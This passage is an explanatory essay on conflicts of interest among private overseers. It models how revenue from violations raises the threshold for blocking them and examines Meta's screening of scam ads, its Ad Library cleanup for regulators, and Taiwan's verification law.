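# When the overseer profits from the violations it is meant to catch

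## How an overseer can profit from what it is meant to stop

Private firms do much of the checking that markets depend on. Advertising platforms screen the ads they carry, rating agencies grade bonds for investors who cannot inspect the borrower, and makers of aircraft and AI models test much of what they sell. An overseer is the person, team or firm that does such checking and can block, fail or report what breaks the rules. A violation is conduct or a product that the overseer's own stated rules forbid. An overseer that earns money from violations has a conflict of interest, because it loses money each time it stops one.

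A test by the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz in November 2025 shows how this works. He wanted to find out how hard it would be to get forbidden advertisements past Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. His advertisements showed cash and cryptocurrency raining down on a man at a computer and asked viewers if they wanted a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's rules ban get-rich-quick promotions. Horwitz told the agencies that sold him access to Meta's advertising system that he did not intend to comply, and they took him on anyway, for a sign-up fee of $30 or less and a slightly higher commission. He planned to spend about $300 on the advertisements. Within 20 minutes of clicking "publish", he saw their status begin to change from "In Review" to "Active". More than 20,000 people saw them. Horwitz received more than three dozen inquiries, including one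 from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work, according to his account in the Pulitzer Prizes' collection of the winning articles, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. He told everyone who inquired that he was a reporter and that the offer was too good to be true.

Rejecting the advertisement would have meant turning away the buyer's money. The sum was trivial, though, and one purchase is weak evidence of how often Meta's screening fails. Horwitz had also bought through accounts that Meta treats leniently. When he tried an ordinary account early on, Meta's systems immediately shut down the flagged advertisement. The wider complaint persists, however, and in December 2026 *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported preliminary European Union findings that Meta had not done enough about scam advertisements.

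### Three arrangements

Scammers pay advertising platforms to run their advertisements, and app stores keep a commission on what fraudulent apps sell. In both cases the overseer's income rises with the number of violations that get through, at least until users start to leave. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models that limit. Its platform labels sellers as good or bad and earns money from their sales. When it labels some bad sellers as good, the share of good sellers falls, but the bad ones sell so much more that revenue still rises. Too much false labelling, however, undermines the market. In one version of the model, the platform earns the most by always labelling good sellers correctly and sometimes labelling bad ones as good, although under some conditions complete accuracy is just as profitable.

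In credit ratings and audits, the party being judged pays the overseer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, find the same feature in financial accounting, food safety, timber certification and carbon offsets, where the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report. Honest and dishonest clients pay the same fee, so the auditor doesn't profit from the violation itself, but it risks losing the next contract if its verdict is harsh.

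Sometimes the overseer belongs to the firm that sells the product. Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing aircraft, and AI companies run many of the tests that decide whether their own models are fit for release. The possible violation is then the firm's own product, and the firm profits by releasing something that a strict test would have held back. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of a report on AI accountability by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says that firms that evaluate themselves "may be more forgiving than external evaluators". It quotes a comment from IEEE, an engineers' association, that letting developers certify their own software is a clear conflict of interest. NTIA still considered self-assessment useful, because company staff have access to material that outsiders lack and internal methods were more mature than external ones in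 2024, but it thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough.

When an AI company hires an outside evaluator instead of testing its own product, some conflict of interest remains because the company pays the evaluator.

### The blocking threshold

Suppose an overseer has a case in front of it, say an advertisement, and puts the probability of a violation at p. It can block the case or let it through. Let r be the revenue it loses by blocking. Let L be its own loss if a violation gets through, in fines, refunds or damaged reputation. And let B be the extra cost of blocking an innocent customer, who may complain, appeal or take later business elsewhere. The cost to the overseer is then:

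| | The case is a violation | The case is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer blocks it | r | r + B |
| Overseer lets it through | L | 0 |

Blocking costs r + (1 − p)B on average, and letting the case through costs pL. Blocking therefore pays when

pL > r + (1 − p)B, that is, when p > (r + B) / (L + B).

The fraction on the right is the blocking threshold, which is how probable a violation must look before the overseer acts. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule for any choice between two actions under uncertainty, which is to choose the one with the lower expected cost. The threshold is a special case of this rule, in which the four costs in the table determine the single probability at which the better action changes.

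If B = $100 and L = $300, an overseer that earns nothing from the case (r = 0) should block at a threshold of 100/400, or 25%. If blocking forfeits $100 of revenue, the threshold doubles to 50%. At r = $280 it is 380/400, or 95%. Each extra dollar of revenue adds a quarter of a percentage point, so the threshold reaches 100% at r = $300. From there on, an overseer that counts only its own money blocks nothing, not even a scam it is sure about. Elkan calls a table of costs reasonable only if the wrong decision costs more than the right one. That condition fails once r reaches L, because passing a known violation then costs the overseer no more than stopping it.

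The table includes harm to victims only to the extent that it comes back to the overseer as L. Suppose each scam also costs its victims $5,000. The overseer with r = $280 still waits for 95% certainty. If it had to reimburse them, L would be $5,300 and the threshold would drop to about 7%.

Banks that issue credit cards are close to this position, since they are liable for fraudulent payments. In an example of Elkan's, a bank earns 2% on a genuine payment it approves and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a genuine payment costs it $20, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. On those numbers, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes roughly 4%, so most of the payments it refuses near that threshold will be genuine.

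The meaning of r depends on the arrangement. For a platform, it is the price of the advertisement. For an auditor or rating agency, it includes the later business that an offended client would take away, which can be worth far more than one fee. For a manufacturer, it is the profit from selling now rather than after a redesign, or from selling at all, which may be the income from an entire product line. L has to be of the same order as r to keep the threshold low. Few firms are likely to work this out case by case. More probably, managers set revenue targets and enforcement budgets, and these determine the thresholds.

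### Telling greed from caution

Meta bans an advertiser only when its systems are at least 95% certain of fraud, according to internal documents that Reuters saw. The example with r = $280 has the same threshold, but we can't infer an overseer's revenue from its threshold alone, because an overseer with no revenue at stake can have the same one. If r = 0, L is still $300, and blocking an innocent customer costs $5,700, the threshold is 5,700/6,000, or 95%. The volunteers who run Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot earn nothing from vandals, and they still let it miss a good deal of vandalism so that it seldom undoes an honest edit.

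Greater patience with the overseer's largest customers doesn't settle the matter either. Those customers bring in more revenue (r), but wrongly cutting one of them off also does more damage (B), so the two rise together.

Better evidence comes from cases where the payer changes and the things under judgment stay the same. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the borrowers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which ordinary caution does not explain. Duflo and colleagues provide stronger evidence with an experiment. They randomly picked half of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat and paid those plants' pollution auditors from a central pool. They also assigned the auditors, fixed the fees and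 checked the results, so it is hard to say how much of any change came from the new payer alone.

A second measurement by somebody with no stake in the result can expose false passes, which are violations that the overseer reports as compliant or lets through. In Gujarat, an independent team did this through backchecks, returning to the same plant, usually within a couple of weeks, to measure the same pollutants at the same places. A gap between the two readings does not prove a motive, since careless auditors also make mistakes. But careless errors should fall on both sides of the true value, so carelessness is a poor explanation if nearly all the errors favour the client.

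Internal documents are the most direct evidence of motive. In the Meta papers, for example, staff discuss enforcement in terms of its "revenue impact". But outsiders usually get such documents through leaks or court orders and rarely see the whole file, so what they see may be unrepresentative. Meta's spokesman said that the documents Reuters had "present a selective view". Internal documents are most convincing when they agree with measurements from outside the company.

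### Four ways detection weakens

A high threshold is the easiest failure to quantify, which may be why it gets the most attention. Low spending on detection does damage earlier, because an overseer that barely looks seldom arrives at a p high enough to act on. Revenue from violators reduces what the overseer is willing to spend. With the same numbers as before, stopping a violation it is sure of saves the overseer L − r, which is $300 when r is zero but only $20 when r is $280. In the second case, a manager who counts only the firm's own money would pay at most $20 to find the violation. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) derives the corresponding result for platforms, which in its model spend on detection only if the fee from a harmful firm is less than the liability they expect from it. In Gujarat, audits often sold for less than the cost of taking pollution readings, so presumably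 some auditors never took them.

A third way is to exempt large payers. In the formula, a big customer has a higher r, but in practice the exemption tends to be procedural: more warnings, a slower review, a manager who has to sign off. The accounts through which Horwitz bought his advertisements worked like this. When Meta's systems flag an advertisement from one of its top Chinese agencies, a person must review it before Meta takes it down, and until then it keeps running and Meta keeps earning. Such privileges are not always suspect, since a customer with a long clean record may be less likely to cheat, in which case p is lower.

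Finally, an overseer may control what outsiders can measure or see. If it chooses the test, the sample or the public records, its results can improve while the number of violations hardly changes. Reuters found an example in Meta's public ad library, which Japanese regulators were searching to judge how well the company dealt with scams. Meta staff identified the search terms people in Japan used, ran them repeatedly, and deleted the apparent scams that came up. Meta says it removed those ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point about the deleted ads, but the searches still became a worse guide to the rest.

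A platform can fix one of these weaknesses and cancel the gain by worsening another. Under pressure, it could cut its threshold from 95% to 50%, lay off half the people who investigate advertisers, and catch no more violations than before. One published figure alone is therefore weak evidence that detection has improved.

### Catering and shopping

When clients pay for verdicts and can choose among several overseers, verdicts may become more favorable in two ways. An overseer may soften its verdict to please the client, which is called catering, or the client may go to several overseers and use the most lenient, which is called shopping. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, try to tell the two apart for collateralized debt obligations, which are pools of loans and bonds that banks divided and sold to investors in the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

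Shopping inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make independent errors, and each is equally likely to rate a bond correctly, one notch too high or one notch too low, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A-. Each agency overrates the bond a third of the time, but a borrower who sees all three ratings and publishes only the best will publish an inflated one in 19 cases out of 27, or about 70%.

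Catering does require the agency to soften its ratings, which it has little reason to do unless the client can go elsewhere. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at the rating agency Moody's, told the official US inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA (top-grade) ratings he wanted. At the time, a bank that disliked a preliminary rating could also pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating hidden. For the agency, r was the difference between that small fee and the full fee, plus any business the bank might have brought later.

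Shopping and catering call for different remedies. Disclosure should be enough to counter pure shopping, because investors who know how many agencies a borrower approached can discount the ratings it chose to publish. Disclosure does much less against catering, because all the published ratings may be too generous. Griffin and colleagues reasoned that if agencies were honest and clients merely shopped, securities with two AAA ratings should be safer than those with only one. They found instead that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and its main rival, S&P, defaulted more often than slices rated by only one of them. They also warned that more competition among agencies, which European regulators were then encouraging, could make ratings worse without safeguards.

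## Meta's screening of scam advertisements

Meta took in $164.5 billion in 2024, almost all of it from advertising, and it relies mostly on software to decide which advertisers to accept. In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series of articles about this screening, based on four years of internal documents by Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff. The articles, which appear in the Pulitzer Prizes collection, also include replies from Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone. Outsiders usually have to guess at an overseer's blocking threshold, its exemptions and how much revenue it will give up to enforce its rules, but the articles give numbers for Meta.

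### An advertisement's path

Customers can buy most advertisements on Facebook or Instagram with only a user account, which requires a name, a birthdate, and an email address or phone number. They then compete with other advertisers in an automated auction for space in users' feeds. Before the bidding starts, Meta's systems estimate the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. If the estimate is 95% or more, Meta bans the advertiser. If it is lower but still suspicious, the advertiser may bid but must pay more than others to win. Meta calls this a "penalty bid".

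If Meta could only ban an advertiser or leave it alone, a 95% threshold would mean that Meta considers wrongly banning one honest advertiser as bad as letting 19 fraudulent ones keep advertising. This assumes that the scores are accurate, but Reuters did not report how often advertisers with a given score turned out to be frauds.

Meta's systems also check the advertisements, and those from its top Chinese agencies get extra human review. Violations count as strikes against the advertiser. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Some bigger spenders, which Meta calls "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes and keep advertising. If Meta bans an advertiser whose identity it hasn't checked, the advertiser can open another account.

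Some scams never lead to a strike because Meta's rules do not cover them. In late 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams targeting people there, and Meta staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest, which included fake concert tickets and job offers from people posing as big technology firms, broke the spirit of the rules but not the letter. In April 2025, staff found $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam advertisements from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies would not flag it. Stone said that Meta removed those advertisements for other reasons. When a platform writes its own rules, a narrow definition of fraud lets scams through, as a high threshold does, and scams outside the definition are not counted as violations.

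Users can report scams that the software misses. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. The staff aimed to lower that to no more than 75%. The reports were about fraudsters who messaged users, so they are only indirect evidence about advertisements. Someone who clicks on a scam advertisement will probably see more of them, because Meta's software chooses advertisements to match each user's apparent interests.

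### How a penalty bid works

Meta introduced penalty bids in 2024, and staff described them as a centerpiece of its work against scams. Some scammers drop out because they cannot make a profit at the higher price these bids impose, and the rest pay Meta more than before.

Suppose ten suspected scammers are each about to win one advertising slot. For each slot, the highest bid from an honest advertiser is $4, the next highest is $3, and the winner pays the runner-up's bid. (Meta's real auctions are more complicated.) Without a penalty, each scammer pays $4. If a penalty doubles the price, each scammer either pays $8 or drops out, in which case an honest advertiser gets the slot for $3.

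| | Scam advertisements shown | Meta's income |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | $40 |
| Penalty, six scammers stay | 6 | $60 |
| Penalty, one scammer stays | 1 | $35 |
| Ban on all ten | 0 | $30 |

In this example, Meta's income falls only if more than eight of the ten leave. Stone said tests in the months after the real program began showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall. So the penalty seems to have deterred some scammers, and Meta earned a little less than it would have without it. Meta probably still earned more than it would have by banning them, since any scammer who stays pays more than the honest advertiser who would take their place.

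The penalty also gives Meta more reason to keep the remaining scammers. Replacing one with an honest advertiser costs Meta $1 in the first row of the table and $5 once the penalty applies. The scammers who can afford the higher price are probably those who take the most money from each victim. If so, losses to the public would fall proportionally less than the number of reports.

Penalty bids make the most sense in doubtful cases. Banning advertisers that are 60% likely to be scammers would be wrong four times in ten, while an honest business might survive a higher price. Penalty bids are harder to defend when Meta already knows that an advertiser is deceptive. In 2024 it found that more than half of the advertisements from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers worldwide, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta raised the company's prices and kept it as a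 customer. Meta says it later cut ties with the company but did not say when. When Reuters sent someone to the company's listed headquarters, the address did not exist.

### The figures and Meta's answers

| What the documents show | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| A projection that 10.1% of 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from scams and other banned advertisements | "Rough and overly-inclusive"; it counted many legitimate advertisements, and the true share was lower |
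| About $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam advertisements, which show clear signs of fraud | No separate answer in the articles |
| Eight flags before Meta blocked a small advertiser; more than 500 strikes for some large ones | No separate answer in the articles |
| A limit of 0.15% of total revenue on what enforcement could cost in the first half of 2025 | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
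| 96% of valid user reports ignored or wrongly rejected in 2023 | No separate answer in the articles |
| Expected fines of up to $1 billion, well below the revenue from scam advertisements | It is not Meta's policy to act only when forced |

Stone declined to give a corrected figure for the 10.1%. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* quotes a slightly different company statement that fraud accounts for less than 10% of revenue. That could be true even if the projection was exactly right, because the 10.1% also included illegal gambling and banned goods. The narrower $7 billion estimate is about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

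Staff also estimated that users saw higher-risk scam advertisements 15 billion times a day. This number counts views, so it is not comparable with the 134 million scam advertisements that Meta said it had removed in 2025 by November. Together, the two estimates for higher-risk advertisements imply that Meta earned a little over a tenth of a cent each time it showed one.

The 0.15% limit came to about $135 million for the half-year. The manager in charge told the team to be cautious and noted that the limit covered honest advertisements blocked by mistake as well as scams. Over six months, Meta earned about $3.5 billion from scam advertisements that it thought carried higher legal risk. The limit equaled about 4% of that revenue, but it was looser than this share suggests, because when Meta blocks an advertisement, another usually takes the slot and Meta loses only the difference in price.

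Meta's targets suggest the same. Executives wanted to cut the share of revenue from banned advertisements from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The first cut alone is nearly three percentage points, far more than 0.15%, so either they expected other advertisers to make up most of the loss or, as Stone said, the limit was not firm. The planned cuts were also gradual. In a 2025 document, staff worried that a sudden drop in income from banned advertisements could upset the company's business projections.

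In 2022, staff wrote of a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection. Meta classed scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem at the time. It told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because these scams upset public figures and advertisers and so threatened Meta's revenue. By 2023 it had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands, and it had told safety staff to limit their use of its computers, which it wanted for virtual reality and AI. Stone said Meta had since greatly increased the number of people working on scam advertising.

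### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these companies grew from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this revenue came from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a team to deal with the problem, and the share fell to 9% in the second half of 2024.

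Meta then asked the team to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive), according to a document from late 2024. Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies and shelved other measures that had done well in internal tests. By mid-2025, the banned share had risen back to about 16%.

Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order Meta to disband it but told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) also quotes Stone's claim that the teams had doubled their goal for reducing scams. But in February 2025, managers stopped trying to bring Chinese advertisements into line with those from the rest of the world and aimed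 only to keep China's share of the global harm from growing. Stone said that this let Meta concentrate on the most serious harms worldwide.

The fall and later rise in the banned share are a fairly good test of whether Meta could have caught more. The share fell when enforcement tightened and rose when it loosened, while the platform and the rules stayed much the same. A fall alone might have been luck or part of a longer trend, but the later rise makes that less likely.

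Still, Meta had no comparison group and changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the team itself contributed. Legitimate spending also affects the banned share. For example, the retailers Shein and Temu spent a combined $17 million a day in 2024, about a third of Meta's Chinese revenue. If they had spent less in 2025, the banned share would have risen without any extra scams. This can't be the whole explanation, because even if both had stopped advertising, the share would have gone from 9% to less than 14%.

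Scammers might also have found ways around the team by mid-2025 if it had stayed. But the episode shows that Meta could halve the problem within about six months. The reduction lowered revenue from banned advertisements by roughly $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1% of Meta's total revenue, before counting what other advertisers would pay for the same space.

Much of the remaining problem involved agency accounts. Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies, pays them a commission of roughly 10%, and has people review their flagged advertisements, a practice staff call "whitelisting" or "mistake prevention". If reviewers are busy, the review can take days or never happen, which gives scammers enough time to reach a huge audience, according to one document. Yinolink, an official partner, advertised an "80% lower chance of suspension" than with other agents.

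The large agencies share their accounts with smaller ones, which find customers of their own. Horwitz, the Reuters reporter whose get-rich-quick advertisements ran in November 2025, bought access to accounts through this chain. Two of them traced back to GatherOne and Cheetah Mobile, both leading partners of Meta. Meta's software produced ten new versions of his advertisements as suggested improvements, including one that read, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He turned them down, partly because some of the claims broke Reuters's rules against false statements. Stone said that Meta forbids its Chinese partners to work with agencies outside China and that it would investigate.

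Staff looked into the protected accounts in May 2025 and found 800 advertising accounts that had brought in $28 million in one month from advertisements that broke Meta's rules. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts under partner protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only a small group of accounts, worth $2.8 million a month, that human reviewers had found to be running overwhelmingly banned advertisements. It first wanted to check that the staff responsible for advertising growth would not object. Stone said the numbers were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

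A stricter policy would have been simple. Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's business integrity operations, told Lazarus that a platform can measure how often each partner's customers break the rules and drop the worst partners every quarter or year. Meta did begin paying lower commissions to agencies that brought in too many bad advertisements, but the May findings came after that change.

### Other explanations

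When Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May 2026, Stone said that the Reuters reporting "distorts our motives", according to the Miami Herald's *California county sues Meta over scam ads*. But he treated the documents as real in his replies, explaining where the 0.15% figure came from and saying that staff had made the 10.1% estimate to justify planned spending on safety. A team that wants a bigger budget may have reason to estimate high. So the documents are good evidence of what staff knew and discussed, but weaker evidence of why executives made a decision. For example, Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg said about the China team.

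Meta's main explanation, given in *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025), is that criminals are always looking for new ways around its systems. It also argues that scams damage the trust on which its advertising business depends. Outside research supports the claim that scammers keep adapting. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study the Chinese market, found that firms there sell tools to make scam advertisements look innocent and that fraudsters use AI to forge identity documents. *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms* (2026), a study for Austria's media regulator, KommAustria, found that scam advertisements often ran for only a few days or hours while new ones kept appearing. Meta had removed 62.4% of the scam advertisements in the study by the time the researchers collected their data.

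Scammers' adaptation can explain why Meta fails to recognize a scammer, but not why an account with 500 strikes stays open. In 2025, a Meta employee started a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts named in one of these reports and found two still active more than six months later, one of them promoting unlicensed casinos. Meta took both down after Reuters asked about them.

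Competitors face many of the same criminals. In April 2025, Meta staff reviewed online forums where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google. Propellerfish likewise found TikTok stricter with Chinese advertisers. But the competitors' records are not good either. European consumer groups reported nearly 900 suspect advertisements to Meta, TikTok and Google between December 2025 and March 2026, and the platforms removed only 27%, according to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*.

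The other innocent explanation, that Meta worries about blocking honest businesses, also has some merit. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States after loosening its rules on speech. Most of that work concerned ordinary posts, which Meta publishes for free, so losing advertisers' money is not its only reason to worry about mistakes. A high threshold and a second check by a human reviewer are both reasonable ways to protect honest advertisers.

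But this explanation does not fit the accounts in the May 2025 sample. Human reviewers had already looked at the worst of them and found that the overwhelming majority of their advertisements were banned, so there was little risk of a mistake. The enforcement team still wanted to ask the growth staff first, and it gave revenue as the reason.

### Fewer reports, more removals

Meta's best evidence of improvement is a decline in user reports of scam advertisements, which Stone said in November 2025 had fallen by 58% worldwide over 18 months. But reports also fall when people give up on reporting, and Platformer doubted that the decline was worth celebrating because Meta's own staff had found that the company ignored so many valid reports.

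Meta (2026) says that it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. It also planned to raise the share of its revenue that comes from advertisers with verified identities from 70% to 90% by the end of 2026. The number of removals can rise because screening improves or because scammers post more. The 92% covers only the advertisements that Meta removed, so scams it never caught do not lower the figure.

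Outsiders have found many scam advertisements that Meta missed. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian research center, estimated that its reports led Meta to remove about 5.9 million scam advertisements in 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). By Meta's figures, it removed about 13 million that year only after someone reported them. If the two counts are comparable, which they may not be, reports from one small organization led to nearly half of those removals. MLex's *Scam ads on Meta platforms pose systemic risk, Austrian regulatory study says* (2026) reported that the Austrian researchers identified more than 634,000 fraudulent or problematic advertisements within three months.

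None of this shows what share of all Meta's advertisements are scams, and as Platformer noted in November 2025, no platform published that number. The market research firm Juniper Research estimated that about 10% of the advertisements that Europeans saw on six social networks in 2025 had links to scams, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Social Media Platforms Earn Billions from Scam Ads*. But the financial company Revolut sponsored the research, and payment firms have an interest in making platforms look responsible for fraud. The estimate also combines Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, Snapchat, X and LinkedIn.

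The newest official assessment, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), is less favorable than Meta's. Published on December 3, it says that millions of scam advertisements drew billions of views in the European Union. It faults Meta for not doing enough to detect fake accounts that post scams in bulk, and for giving users poor tools to report them. It also says that the risk stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta told the Associated Press it "firmly" rejected the findings, which it can still contest. A largely unchanged risk is hard to reconcile with a 58% fall in user reports, unless most of the improvement happened outside Europe or people are reporting fewer of the scams they see.

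## Laws and lawsuits that make scam advertising cost the platform

In 2023, after a surge in advertisements for investment scams, Taiwan passed a law requiring social media platforms to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products. Regulators also told Meta to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. They gave Meta more time when it asked, but it did too little in the following months to satisfy them. In 2024 they extended the rule to all advertisers and told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper. It then rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline, according to the Reuters articles in the Pulitzer Prizes collection.

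A fine of that size greatly lowers the blocking threshold. Suppose an unverified advertiser would spend $300, and turning away an honest one costs Meta a further $100. With L at $180,000, the threshold is 400/180,100, or about 0.2%. Few unverified advertisers seem that unlikely to be scammers, so the simplest policy is to refuse everyone who won't show identification. But this assumes that regulators catch every scam. If they catch one in a hundred, the expected fine is $1,800 and the threshold rises to 21%. A government that relies on fines therefore needs its own way to detect scams. Taiwan built a portal where citizens report fraud and an AI system that scans advertisements on Meta's platform.

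Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations. Meta's internal figures imply it sold about $1.9 billion of advertising a year there, so the threat of fines seems to have mattered far more than the fines themselves. The $180,000 fine applies only to ads from unverified advertisers, so it gives Meta a strong reason to check identities but no extra reason to catch a scammer who has passed the check.

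### How much verification helped

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter regulation had reduced scam advertisements involving investments by 96% and those involving impersonation by 94% over the past year. Meta's own tests found a much smaller effect in Taiwan and Singapore, where requiring verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29%.

Both figures could be right. The ministry was describing a year of fines, scanning and public reports as well as verification, while Meta measured the immediate effect of verification alone. The ministry also counted only two types of scam, and Meta's figure seems to cover all of them. If those two types made up 300 of every 1,000 scam advertisements, a 95% fall would remove 285, or 28.5% of the total. Still, the ministry had an interest in showing that its policy worked, and Reuters does not explain how the ministry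 counted. If it relied on public reports or on what its scanner recognized, it would have missed scammers who changed their methods.

Another Meta analysis found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as many problematic ads as verified ones. If that compares total amounts, removing every unverified advertiser would still leave a third of the problematic ads. An identity check does not reveal what somebody plans to advertise, and scammers can forge documents or rent another firm's account. In late 2025, Singapore's home affairs ministry still complained that scammers used Meta's products more than any others. It planned to broaden its verification rules, including some that require facial recognition to stop scammers from impersonating public figures.

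### Scams that move abroad

Meta lets advertisers run the same advertisement in several countries. When Taiwan's rules block an unverified advertiser there, Meta's software shows the advertisement more often in the other countries. A scammer who divides $1,000 evenly among five countries spends $200 in each. If one country blocks the scammer, the same budget can put $250 into each of the other four. The scams disappear from that country, but the total amount of scam advertising stays the same, and so does Meta's income.

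Meta's staff found this pattern in experiments. "Revenue was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries," a March 2025 document reads, adding that harm would be rerouted too. Taiwan's results therefore overstate the global benefit. The rerouting also makes Meta's compliance less impressive, because obeying a verification rule in one small market costs little when most of the money comes back through others.

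Meta staff concluded that enforcing verification in only some countries would mostly move scams to others. In notes they prepared for Zuckerberg, they warned that regulators there would probably crack down too. Stone, Meta's spokesman, could not say whether Zuckerberg received the notes.

### Japan and the Ad Library

Japan might have been one of those countries. In 2024 its regulators were upset about fraudulent investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared they would require it to verify every advertiser. The regulators were checking for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public database opened in 2018. Meta staff called this a "simple test" of the company's effectiveness.

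Meta stepped up enforcement in Japan, ran the searches that people there used, and deleted the scams it found. Within a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 scams in a week and none in the last four days. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a prominent legislator, told a local news outlet that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing. Japan did not require verification, though nobody knows whether it would have without the cleanup.

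Stone said this was not misleading because Meta also removes the advertisements from its platforms, so fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams overall. But the library is a reliable guide to the overall fall only if Meta deletes scams without regard to what regulators search for. Suppose there are 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' keywords find 500. If Meta deletes those 500, the regulators see scams fall by 100%, while the real fall is 5%. Internal documents describe the aim as making problem advertisements "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", which is hard to reconcile with a simple effort to remove as many scams as possible.

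Meta later built keyword lists for other countries and changed the library so that any advertisement that appears in a search goes through its enforcement checks again. This second check catches some real scams, but it also gives a regulator who chooses keywords at random a cleaner sample than users see, because an advertisement in someone's feed may have passed only one check. Regulators would do better with evidence that Meta can't anticipate, such as advertisements copied from volunteers' feeds.

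The searches became part of what staff called a "general global playbook" for delaying mandatory verification. About a year before it expects a new rule, Meta offers a voluntary scheme and asks for time to let it work. Six months later it verifies "new and risky" advertisers, and if regulators still require full verification, it asks for an extension. In Hong Kong, a Meta lobbyist reported in July 2025 that the company had helped regulators draft an anti-scam charter that "does not introduce new commitments". Stone denied that Meta tries to stall or weaken regulation. The Hong Kong regulators said they did not themselves have the power to require verification.

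### The price of checking everyone

Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion to implement and reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion at 2024 levels. Staff thought the company could introduce verification in any country within six weeks. They also worried that requiring it of every advertiser might drive customers away from a smaller Meta business, a subscription that includes a verified badge and costs up to $349.99 a month.

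The potential benefit of universal verification was also large. According to a 2022 internal analysis, seven in ten new advertisers were promoting scams, banned goods or low-quality products. Stone said Meta disables many such accounts quickly, some on the day they open, and called verification "not a silver bullet". In November 2024, staff proposed announcing a goal of universal verification so that Meta could set its own definitions and timetable. The company planned the announcement for early 2025, postponed it and then canceled it. Its later target of getting 90% of revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026 is a partial step toward that goal.

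Google faces a similar conflict of interest but began moving to universal verification in 2020, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta's figure at the time was 70%, but this was the share of its revenue that came from verified advertisers. Since large advertisers are more likely to be verified, the share of advertisers was probably lower. Meta asked a company that works with Google what the checks would cost and was told at least $20 per advertiser. One document says this was too expensive, while Stone says the process took too long. Either way, Google's choice shows that a platform can accept the expense without a worldwide mandate.

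### When liability improves screening

Governments could also make platforms compensate victims. Hua and Spier work out how large such payments should be when a platform must spend money on screening to tell honest advertisers from harmful ones.

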